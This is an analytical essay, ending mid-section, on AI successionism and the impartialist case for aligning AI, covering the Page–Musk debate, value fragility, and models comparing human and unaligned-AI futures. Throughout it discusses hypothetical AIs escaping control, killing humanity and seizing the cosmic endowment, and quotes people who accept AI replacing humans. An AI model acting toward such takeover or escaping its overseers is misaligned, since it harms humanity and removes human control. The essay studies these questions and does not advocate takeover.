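# Would Unaligned AI Successors Be Worth Having? The Impartial Case for Alignment and Its Critics

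## The dispute over AI successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humans as the beings who control or populate the future. Some supporters argue from moral philosophy that a mind matters because of what it can feel or want, whether it runs on neurons or on chips, so they see no reason why a civilisation of AIs should be worth less than a human one. Many critics reject that premise. Others accept it but still oppose handing over the future, because they expect most AI successors to make poor use of it. These critics disagree with successionists mostly about what AIs would do.

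The best-known clash over AI successors took place in July 2015 at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, where Musk debated Larry Page, then chief executive of Google. Tegmark (2017), who was there, describes the debate in *Life 3.0*. Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and was nearly certain that things would go well if humans neither blocked nor enslaved the new minds. He also thought that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page answered by calling Musk "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

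*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources eventually, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to a 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, but Tegmark, who was there, dates it to 18 July 2015. In April 2026 Musk told a jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so a founding story about defending humanity suited his case. *Ego, fear and money* mentions a second motive for founding OpenAI, Musk's anger at losing the AI company DeepMind to Google.

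Page claimed that minds made of silicon can matter, and he predicted that free digital minds would almost certainly do well. Musk was challenging the prediction. Calling Musk a "specieist" defends only the first claim. The remark about the best winning has a similar gap, because winning a contest for resources shows only that the winner is good at such contests.

### The dispute today

Successionists now hold conferences. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "Worthy Successor". Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* explains that he uses the phrase for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in humanity's place. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want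 AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist talked of merging humans with AI and letting the AI direct the result. A researcher from a major AI company said he did not mind if humans died out altogether, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

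It is hard to say how many people hold this view. Samuel calls it highly influential and denies that it is fringe. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it niche in the AI world but notes that some of its believers are influential. The two descriptions are compatible, and a successionist's guest list doesn't measure opinion in the industry. *Why I am not a successionist* extends the charge to people who work on AI safety, giving one writer's impression that a large fraction of them would endorse a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI replacing humanity.

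Resignation is also easy to mistake for enthusiasm. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence, benevolent if all goes well, to rule over everyone. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no way to stop it and feared extinction more. He is predicting a handover that a successionist would welcome or at least accept.

Musk's own position has become less clear. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment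 War?*, collects reactions to the post, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post can be read that way, but it leaves open whether humans would go to the stars too. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that he still warns about the risks of AI.

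Critics also disagree about the label. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that it lets too many people escape criticism. On Torres's account, much of Silicon Valley wants posthumans to replace the biological species but insists that they be transformed versions of existing people, such as minds uploaded to computers. Such a mind would keep much of its human character. The harder case is an AI built from scratch, with goals that may be unlike anyone's.

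### How impartial concern leads to successionism

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A dog is one, on most views. A car is not, although wrecking it may wrong its owner. An impartialist gives equal weight to equal interests, whatever species the being belongs to and whatever material its mind runs on. Impartialism by itself does not say how to compare one whole future with another, and for that many impartialists turn to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who lives in them:

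V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of the i-th moral patient and n is the number of moral patients who ever exist. For hedonistic utilitarians, welfare is pleasure minus suffering, while for preference utilitarians it is the degree to which a being gets what it wants.

The total view ranks futures by their sum of welfare, whether or not the individuals in them are human. Suppose a human future contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and an AI future contains 100 billion digital minds with a welfare of 10 each. The totals are 500 billion and 1,000 billion, so on this view the AI future is twice as good, even though every individual in it has a worse life. Many philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject the total view, and an impartialist can do so too. But the case for successionism is strongest on the total view, because digital minds could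 be very numerous. Software is easy to copy and can run beyond Earth without air or food.

The argument is that species and material do not matter in themselves and that some AIs could be moral patients, so a civilisation of those AIs could hold as much good as a human civilisation, and perhaps far more. If so, someone who prefers the human future merely because it is human has a bias they need to justify.

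One response is to reject the impartial standpoint, as Samuel does in Vox, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. Many people will find this argument sufficient, but it will not persuade a reader who already believes that all minds count equally.

The reply that does address such a reader is that most AIs that do not share human values would create little of value, even by a broad standard that gives digital minds full weight. On this view, impartial concern is itself a reason to align AI before it gains control of the future.

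Both sides agree that an AI civilisation could hold enormous good. They dispute whether it would, which depends first on what its members are like. Which of their traits matter depends on the moral theory. Page told Tegmark over dinner that the question of machine consciousness was a red herring. A hedonistic utilitarian can't accept that, because an AI that feels nothing adds no pleasure to the total, however intelligent it is. A preference utilitarian has to decide whether a want that nobody feels counts as a want at all.

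### Cosmopolitan value and the paperclip maximiser

The "broad standard" in that reply is called cosmopolitan value. It counts strange, non-human ways of living as good if they are good for those who live them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, observes in *Cosmopolitan value* that people have often found strangers' ways repugnant or baffling and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan accepts in advance that this will happen again, with aliens or with machines.

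Successionists tend to assume that anyone who wants to control AI has failed to learn that a good future need not be human. Yudkowsky replies that alignment researchers learned this too, often from the same science fiction, and would be glad to see a weird galactic civilisation of non-organic beings who appreciate their own daily lives. But they expect unaligned AI to produce something else. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns all the resources it can reach into paperclips or some other worthless object. On this view, the two camps share the same values but disagree about what unaligned AI would do. Yudkowsky predicts that a successionist who really understood what was going on in the paperclip maximiser's universe would be as horrified as anyone.

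Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, contrasts two futures to similar effect in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). In the happy one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They make art that humans could not understand, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the other, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and spreads as a cloud of tiny machines. It is not conscious, makes no art, and studies physics only to help it make paperclips. Alexander could accept the robots as successors, and he expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

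Nobody defends the paperclip maximiser. It shows that a successor could be cleverer than humans and still worthless, so intelligence doesn't guarantee value. But an AI that people might actually build may not be much like it. To cover those AIs, the argument depends mostly on Yudkowsky's further thesis that value is fragile to errors in an AI's goals.

### Two senses of alignment

People use "alignment" to mean either that an AI is trying to do what the people it works for want or that its goals are in fact good. An AI can have one of these properties without the other. A system that faithfully serves a dictator does what its user wants, but its goals may be dreadful. A system that escapes its makers' control and fills a galaxy with flourishing minds has excellent goals, even though nobody asked it to do this.

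Here, an unaligned AI is one that is not trying to do what the people it works for want. Its goals may still happen to be good, and if its control of the future would be good too, it is a good successor. Under this definition, the claim that unaligned AIs would create little value is a factual claim that could be false. If "aligned" instead meant "has good goals", the claim would be close to true by definition.

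The narrower meaning also exposes a gap in the impartialists' argument. They value an AI's obedience to humans only as a means to good outcomes. To get from "most unaligned AIs would waste the future" to "align AI with humans", they need a reason to think humans would use the same resources better. Alexander offers a more practical link between the two properties. He thinks building a successor worth being proud of takes the same kind of work as building one people could trust to decide humanity's fate. That seems plausible, though he asserts it more than he argues for it.

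### Interests, goals and force

People arguing about AI successors often treat three separate questions as one: whether an AI's own interests matter morally, whether its goals are good, and whether it would be justified in taking control by force.

The charge of speciesism concerns whether an AI's interests count. If an AI can suffer, its suffering matters even though it is made of silicon. But a moral patient can have terrible goals. Human tyrants, for example, are moral patients, and it doesn't follow that they ought to rule. Conversely, an AI with no inner life would have no interests to count, but its rule could still be good if it governed the galaxy carefully for the benefit of billions of conscious beings.

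To consider replacement by force, Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, and they have hopes of their own. He asks whether humans should use a trick to defeat them if they could find one, and bets that even Page would say yes. He compares the charge of specieism to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. For him, the case is settled by rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate however fine their civilisation was.

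A strict total utilitarian can't say quite that. If only total welfare matters, killing is wrong because of its effect on that total, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. So impartialists who agree about an AI's interests, and even about its goals, can still disagree about a violent takeover. But Alexander makes a second point that a utilitarian can use, which is that aliens who want to exterminate humanity are not as superior as they think. Willingness to kill billions of people for their resources is evidence that a mind has bad goals. Another objection concerns consent. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion do not want digital beings to take over. That figure is rhetorical and doesn't come from a poll, but a successor that arrived against the wishes of nearly everyone would have to impose itself somehow.

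### Why the stakes are cosmic

Both sides talk about galaxies because, if the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it, most of what is at stake lies beyond Earth, where almost all matter and energy is. Yudkowsky calls this whole stock of resources the "cosmic endowment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that self-copying probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. The estimate assumes technology that does not exist and no rival civilisation on the way, so it is little more than a guide to scale.

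One digital mind per star, across 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, would outnumber the people alive today by about 700 million to one. On the total view, the death of every living human would be a catastrophe, but one that the far future could in principle make up for many times over. Most people find this part of successionist reasoning monstrous. The same arithmetic also counts against successionism, because an AI that killed no one but used all those stars to make paperclips would cause a far greater loss than the extinction of present-day humanity.

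## The impartial case against unaligned successors, step by step

Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement with successionists to "a difference of empirical predictions", not to different views about how far moral concern should extend. He made his own prediction on a page about cosmopolitan value that he wrote for the reference site Arbital and last edited in January 2017.

This prediction, called the Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value, is that agents with random utility functions (which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them) would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the value that the cosmic endowment makes possible. Yudkowsky means this to hold even for an observer who understood exactly what was going on and tried to take a very embracing view of it. This rules out the reply that a machine civilisation only looks barren to people who haven't yet learned to appreciate it.

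The thesis is about random goals, but an AI that learns from human writing and human feedback won't have goals drawn at random. The thesis therefore applies to real systems only if training leaves their goals about as far from anything good as random goals would be. Someone can accept the thesis and still reject this further prediction.

Yudkowsky had long answered successionists this way. In a 2009 essay collected on Read the Sequences, he wrote that the future would be worth having only if people kept steering it, and he described those who disagreed as trying to be cosmopolitan. A little evidence suggests that other critics of successionism think as he does. When someone attributed resistance to AI autonomy to partiality towards humans, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the same people would be considerably more open to aliens. He thought they were pessimistic about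 how AIs would behave, and probably too pessimistic. This is only his impression of the people he argues with, but partiality towards humans would not explain why they would be more open to aliens than to AIs.

Some of the disagreement is still about values. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would probably be a tragedy compared with a future of full and varied lives. A strict hedonistic utilitarian would call it close to the best possible outcome. Neither side has made a factual mistake, so anyone who predicts how much value an AI would lose has to say first what they count as valuable.

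### The premises

Few people have written the impartial case out in full. Greenblatt, who accepts its conclusion, has listed the questions he thinks it turns on, but he left his own argument for another day and called the gap embarrassing for the field. Assembled from his list, Yudkowsky's page and the book supplement, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. (Moral) Equal interests deserve equal weight, whatever species a being belongs to and whatever its mind runs on.
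2. (Moral) Strange ways of living are good if they are good for those who live them. A future that is good for nobody has no value, however elaborate it is.
3. (Moral) More good is better, roughly in proportion, so most of what is at stake lies in how someone uses the resources beyond Earth.
4. (Prediction) Whoever controls the most capable AI will decide how to use most of those resources, and will go on deciding for a very long time.
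5. (Prediction) Resources that go to other purposes produce little value by accident.
6. (Prediction) An unaligned AI would deliberately use very little of what it controls to create value.
7. (Prediction) Humans who keep control, with aligned AI to help them, would use a good deal more.
8. (Conclusion) So a future under human control is worth much more, in expectation, than one under unaligned AI, and an impartialist has reason to want AI aligned before it can take over.

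The argument accepts Page's claim that silicon minds count fully, but a reader can still reject the third premise. Someone who thinks a future with a hundred billion flourishing people would already be about as good as it needs to be won't care much what happens to the remaining galaxies.

The prediction about lasting control gives people who value diversity a reason to keep some minds out of power. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. An AI that wanted resources and had no interest in other perspectives would prevent any other civilisation from arising in its region of space. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the worry that a society which tolerates everyone will end up controlled by the intolerant. They can imagine a diverse civilisation one day choosing to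 create a few minds that don't care about variety or sentience, with guardrails in place, but they object to giving such a mind absolute power at the start.

They also include a parable that Soares wrote in 2023, which bears on the premise that a future must be good for somebody. An AI engineer says he isn't worried about an AI with one simple goal, because he expects its values to be complex, and he values complexity. The AI then escapes, burns everyone for fuel and builds galaxies of puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. But the puppets feel nothing and there is no audience. The AI, which never had feelings either, has long since had itself taken apart, so its elaborate goal has been fully achieved without benefiting anyone.

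Making the AI conscious would not be enough to fix this, because for an impartialist who adds up welfare, what the AI builds usually matters more than its own welfare. If the builder of the puppet shows had enjoyed its work, that would have added the welfare of one mind, or of however many copies it kept running, but nearly all its matter and energy would still have gone into puppets.

### A simple model

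The formula below makes it easier to see how much the argument depends on each prediction. It is a simplification made for this report, and none of the writers discussed here uses it.

V = x + (1 − x)b

V is the value of a future as a fraction of the best achievable with the same resources. The directed share, x, is the fraction of resources that the controllers deliberately use to create what is valuable, and each unit of it counts as 1. The rest, 1 − x, goes to other purposes, such as industry, status or paperclips, and each unit yields a by-product value, b. If b is 0.01, a galaxy of factories holds a hundredth as much value as a galaxy devoted to good lives, perhaps because some of the minds that run the factories enjoy themselves.

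Write x_H for the directed share under human control and x_A for the share under unaligned AI. If b is the same in both futures, then

V_H − V_A = [x_H + (1 − x_H)b] − [x_A + (1 − x_A)b] = (x_H − x_A)(1 − b)

The second factor appears because moving a unit of resources to a deliberately good use gains 1 but loses the b it was already producing.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If humans direct 5% of their resources to creating value (x_H = 0.05), the AI directs 0.1% (x_A = 0.001), and by-products are almost worthless (b = 0.001), then V_H = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051 and V_A = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002. Human control is then worth about 25 times as much as AI control. If b rises to 0.2 and the directed shares stay the same, human control yields 0.240 and AI control 0.201, so human control is worth only about 1.2 times as much.

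### Three ways to defeat the argument

A critic can raise b, raise x_A or lower x_H. Each of the last three rows in the table changes one number from the first case by enough to lower the ratio to about 1.2.

| Change | x_H | x_A | b | V_H | V_A | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0510 | 0.0020 | 25 | 0.0490 |
| Higher b | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2400 | 0.2008 | 1.2 | 0.0392 |
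| Higher x_A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0510 | 0.0410 | 1.2 | 0.0100 |
| Lower x_H | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 | 1.2 | 0.0004 |

The ratio is the same in those three rows, but the gap is not. Raising b to 0.2 shrinks the gap by only a fifth, because valuable by-products make both futures better. On the total view, the remaining gap is still enormous. It is 0.0392 of Bostrom's 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, which equals the value of about 2 × 10¹⁷ stars put to the best possible use. A critic who relies on by-products has therefore shown that losing control to AI is much less bad than losing civilisation altogether, but not that alignment is unimportant to an impartialist. In the first case, an AI takeover destroys 96% of the value of the human future, nearly as much as an asteroid that left nobody behind. With the higher b, it destroys about 16%.

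*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the claim that significantly delaying AI for the sake of alignment is clearly good on a total utilitarian view. Greenblatt at first took the paper to assume that most value would be a by-product of ordinary economic activity, whether under humans or AIs, but he later acknowledged that he had partly misread it. He thinks nearly all the value in a future will come from someone trying to create value. He estimates that only a tiny fraction of computation will go to economic production, that only part of that will involve minds that matter, and that those minds will count for much less than minds designed to have good lives. If he is right, b is the product of several small numbers.

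Critics can raise x_A by arguing that unaligned AIs would want better things than the case for alignment assumes. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* observes that current models are nicer, more patient and more selfless than people, and argues that human-level AI would plausibly meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. A more cautious critic says only that nobody knows what AIs will want, so impartialists should treat the two futures as equally good until they learn more. In the model, this means setting expected x_A equal to expected x_H, which is a fairly strong claim. Greenblatt rejects this indifference because he thinks people can already make much more specific guesses about the goals that training produces.

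Lowering x_H implies a bleaker outlook. If humans would also waste nearly everything, the two futures are similar because both are poor. Keeping control would then gain little unless people also got better at using it. Someone who lowers x_H and someone who raises b can agree that the ratio is 1.2 while expecting very different futures.

Many arguments lower both directed shares at once. People may turn out to be selfish, for example, and so may AIs. Greenblatt thinks such considerations reduce both sides equally, so we need to compare only the altruistic part of each. That is fully right only if by-products are worth nothing. If both directed shares in the first case are divided by ten, human control is worth about 5.5 times as much, down from 25, because by-products now make up more of the total in both futures.

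Even if most unaligned AIs would create little value, the expected value of unaligned AI could be substantial, because a few good outcomes can dominate the average. V is linear in x, so an impartialist who maximises expected value can put the average x_A into the formula. Suppose an unaligned AI has a 10% chance of directing 0.05 of its resources to value, the same share as humans, and otherwise directs 0.001. Human control is then worth about seven times as much as unaligned AI control. If there is instead a 5% chance that the AI would devote all its resources to what is valuable, the human advantage disappears, even though 95% of unaligned AIs are still nearly worthless.

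Yudkowsky and Soares's own estimates allow for this. In *Losing the Future*, they guess that a superintelligence is significantly less than 50% likely to care about consciousness, and less likely still to care about happy experiences, though they add that it wouldn't shock them if it did. A superintelligence that cared about happiness might still care more about other things, so these guesses don't directly give a value for x_A. But anyone who takes them at face value needs some further reason to think the caring would produce little value before treating x_A as negligible.

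### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that b may differ between futures. In the first case, the AI uses 99.9% of its resources for other purposes, so even a small increase in the value of its by-products adds a lot to the total. If that value were 0.05 under AI control and unchanged under human control, the two futures would be equal. This could happen if an AI economy ran on vast numbers of conscious workers who enjoyed their work, while humans ran theirs on unfeeling machines. By-products could also be worth more under human control. In either future, b could be negative if the workers suffered, which the first two cases don't allow for.

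The model also assumes that every directed unit is equally well spent, which Greenblatt doubts. He thinks that of two kinds of mind trying to create good experiences, one could easily produce a hundred times less value per unit of computation than the other, at least by the other's standards, because they would disagree about which experiences are best. With a hundredfold gap, an AI that spent 5% of its resources on what it considered good lives would add only as much value as a directed share of 0.0005, which is less than the AI in the first case would add.

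The model assumes that both futures have the same resources and that whoever controls each future stays in charge throughout. In reality, the controllers might share power, change their minds or lose territory to someone else.

Finally, V has no separate term for the people alive now, whose deaths would hardly change a sum over the accessible universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call the killing of humanity a grotesque tragedy, whatever follows it. They think backing off from superintelligence for now would both protect people today and serve the far future, so they see no conflict between the two. That helps their position, but anyone who wants the model to count the killing itself as a wrong has to add another moral premise.

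### Soares's estimates

Soares put rough numbers on the comparison in a 2022 essay, which Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's draft. Bensinger gave him seven grades of future and asked how likely each was under four controllers: humans with superintelligence that they can aim at what they ideally want, humans who never build superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species that solved its own alignment problem, and misaligned AI built by humans. Soares called his numbers off-the-cuff and expected to find some of them inconsistent on reflection.

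Soares's most detailed figures concern humans who never build superintelligence. The table converts his odds to percentages. In the first column of figures, humans keep control of the part of the universe they can reach. The second column takes into account that they might lose it, which Soares thought likely. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humans, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control.

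| Grade | Meaning | Humans keep control | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with the lives of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Less good, though no worse than emptiness, with plenty of consciousness | 7% | 15% |
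| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no consciousness | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than emptiness | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% | About 0% |

In the last column, the two utopias total 18%. About 16 points of that come from the scenario where humans keep control, which has one-fifth of the weight. The other four-fifths is assigned to aliens and their runaway AIs, and adds about two points.

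Soares suspected a large drop in value at each step from humans with superintelligence, to humans without it, to a random alien species, to a random misaligned AI. He ranked aliens above misaligned AI because they evolved, as humans did, and he therefore expected their values to overlap more with human values. He expected misaligned AI, by default, to produce a wasteland of "molecular squiggles", tiny structures that happen to satisfy some goal left over from training. He was also about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated random superintelligences would be conscious. He said that if he was wrong about this, he could see more cases in which misaligned AI turned out well.

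His ranking depends as much on his confidence in humans as on his pessimism about AI. An 82% chance of some kind of utopia implies that humans would put most of the reachable universe to good use, so his x_H must be far above the 0.05 in the first case. He admitted that he was much less cynical about humanity than the people around him.

One reader started filling in their own probabilities but gave up because they couldn't tell what "value" meant. They wondered whether it meant the average of what living humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If so, they complained, the exercise added a second uncertain question to the first, since nobody knows what people would want then. Bensinger replied that readers should use their own conception of what is good. That makes the form easier to complete, but two people could then agree about every future event and still enter different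 numbers.

In his essay Soares did answer a related complaint, that preferring human values to those of a random alien isn't cosmopolitan. He argued that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value, that it doesn't mean averaging over every possible goal, and that it can't require indifference between a galaxy of strange, friendly people and a galaxy of paperclips. His argument explains why a cosmopolitan may have preferences about who inherits the stars, but not how much better one grade of future is than the next.

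A later essay, Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome*, offers a way to measure how much better one future is than another. One future is twice as good as another if a coin flip between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as the lesser future for certain. The seven grades have no such scale, so Soares's percentages can't be combined into an expected value. Someone who wouldn't give up a "pretty good" future for a coin flip between a strong utopia and extinction values the utopia less than twice as much, and may read the table's last column as a 39% chance of success. Someone who thinks the utopia is a thousand times better will care about little besides the 18% chance of reaching it.

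## Why a small error in an AI's goals could cost most of the value

Yudkowsky's thesis about random goals doesn't cover an AI that shares most human values but misses or distorts a few. The impartial case relies on value fragility to show that this AI would also lose most of the future's value. Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimising slightly different goals leads to outcomes that differ greatly in value.

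Yudkowsky made the claim in "Value is Fragile", the essay in which he urged people to keep steering the future. It dates from 29 January 2009 (*[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals.

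Yudkowsky's examples are minds that hold almost every human value. One lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third might care about real discoveries but not about experience, and so make discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

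Yudkowsky thinks more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal on its own, but not that all of them would be. The essay states this conclusion more than it argues for it. He says a full defence would draw on about 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he assumes readers know them.

Yudkowsky sketches an argument that a capable AI need not share human boredom, even though an agent that never tries anything new will fail. He draws on a standard trade-off in AI research between exploration, which means trying new options, and exploitation, which means using the best option found so far. An efficient agent explores only as much as is useful for its goal, then repeats the best option indefinitely. Humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. One critic argued that boredom would emerge in almost any goal-directed system, and imagined a gold-mining agent that would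 abandon unprofitable research but never tire of digging holes. The example seems to support Yudkowsky, since a galaxy full of holes is the kind of future he fears. Random variety wouldn't improve such a future. He points out in *In Praise of Boredom* that slightly different pixel colours don't turn the same video game level into a new experience.

Two years later Yudkowsky presented the argument to AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). "Friendly AI" was his name for the problem of making sure that a superintelligence leads to a good outcome. He writes that people new to the problem tend either to propose a simple design that supposedly solves it or to object that humans needn't or shouldn't constrain what they create. He thinks the problem has a solution, though not a simple one. He recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis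 for further reflection, which leaves room for moral progress.

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy, which Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* reproduces, is his ten-digit telephone number. Dialling nine of the digits correctly may not reach "a person who is 90% similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky". The analogy assumes that goals work the same way. Phone numbers are arbitrary codes, so people with similar numbers need not be similar, whereas a photograph with a tenth of its pixels missing is still easy to recognise. Anyone who uses the analogy has to show that goals are more like phone numbers than photographs.

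### Complexity without fragility

The phone number analogy combines three claims that can be true or false separately: human values are complex, losing one part of them ruins the whole, and strong optimisation magnifies small differences.

The complexity claim is the easiest to defend. The reference entry *Complexity of value* describes it as the absence of any "simple core to normativity", where normativity covers everything about what one ought to do. The entry contrasts this with finding out the truth, where an AI that learns to answer many kinds of question correctly has probably learned a general method that works on new ones too, much as humans came to understand general relativity although no hunter-gatherer needed it. If values have no such core, an AI that learned to act well on problems A, B and C could still act badly on problem D.

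The main evidence that human values are complex is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. These values don't seem to reduce to one another, and *Complexity of value* concludes that nobody could properly write them out in one page of computer code. It concedes that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes something good.

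One critic offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a counterexample. Its programmers gave it a rule with about 8,000 parts for scoring positions, but anyone who lost the rule could rebuild something as good from the single aim of winning at chess. Perhaps the items on Frankena's list are also means to some simpler end. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had valued those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers had wanted. The reply works for anything people value for itself, but it doesn't settle which things those are, and a hedonist thinks pleasure is the only one.

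Values can be complex without being fragile, just as you can forget the milk on a long shopping list and still use the bread. Complex values also don't require a complicated future. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that agents who inherited the full complexity of human values could still choose a simple one. So an AI civilisation that looks simple has not necessarily failed.

### Omission and misweighting

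A small example shows when one missing part is fatal. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between two goods. It spends x on making lives happy and y on making them varied. (The x here is an amount of one good, not the directed share in the earlier model.) Suppose also that the true value of the result is

U = √(xy), with x + y = 1

The two goods multiply, so a world that lacks either one is worth nothing, however much it has of the other. The best split is half and half, which gives a value of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

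An AI that cares only about x spends everything on it. Then y = 0 and U = 0.

Now suppose an AI values both goods but gives them the wrong weights. It maximises xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, where a is the weight on x and the correct weight is 0.5. This is the same as maximising the logarithm, a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = (1 − a)/(1 − x), so x = a. The AI divides its spending between the goods in proportion to its weights, and the true value is √(a(1 − a)).

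| Weight on x (and share spent on it) | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.490 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.458 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

With a = 0.9, the AI gives happiness nine times as much weight as variety, when they in fact matter equally. It still gets 60% of the best possible value. Smaller errors hardly matter. If the weight is off by d, the true value is √(0.25 − d²), or about 0.5 − d² for small d, so an error of 0.1 loses only 2% of the best possible value. In this example, omitting happiness or variety loses all the value, but misweighting them is comparably bad only when it is so extreme that it amounts to omission. An AI that gives variety a thousandth of its concern loses 94% of the value.

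The result depends on multiplying the goods. If we add them instead, so that U = √x + √y, the best split is again half and half and gives about 1.41. An AI that ignores y spends everything on x and gets 1, which is 71% of the best. The extra spending on x makes up for part of the loss of y. If U = x + y, ignoring y loses no value.

The claim that losing one part ruins the whole is largely a moral claim about how goods combine. An essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, makes the most developed recent case that their values multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily amid abundance, then list single flaws that could each remove most of its value. It might be far too small, treat digital minds as property, or be full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy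 or growth. A hedonist would instead see it as a flaw to spend the resources on anything other than such beings.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the same work, represents value as the product of many such factors. If there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the last has an average of 0.91 but a product of only 0.1. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that mostly-great futures are rare even among those that do well on average. It counts a future as "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, so an AI that achieved 60% of the best feasible value would qualify. A future can therefore fall short of "mostly great" and still be worth far more than Yudkowsky's "almost nothing".

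The figures also depend on the scale used to measure value. If value were xy instead of √(xy), the AI with a weight of 0.9 would get 0.09 out of a possible 0.25, or 36%. Both formulas rank every split in the same order, so we can't use intuitions about which world is better to choose between them. An impartialist who thinks that twice the resources can do twice the good has a reason to prefer the square root, because doubling x and y doubles √(xy) but quadruples xy.

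### How hard the AI pushes

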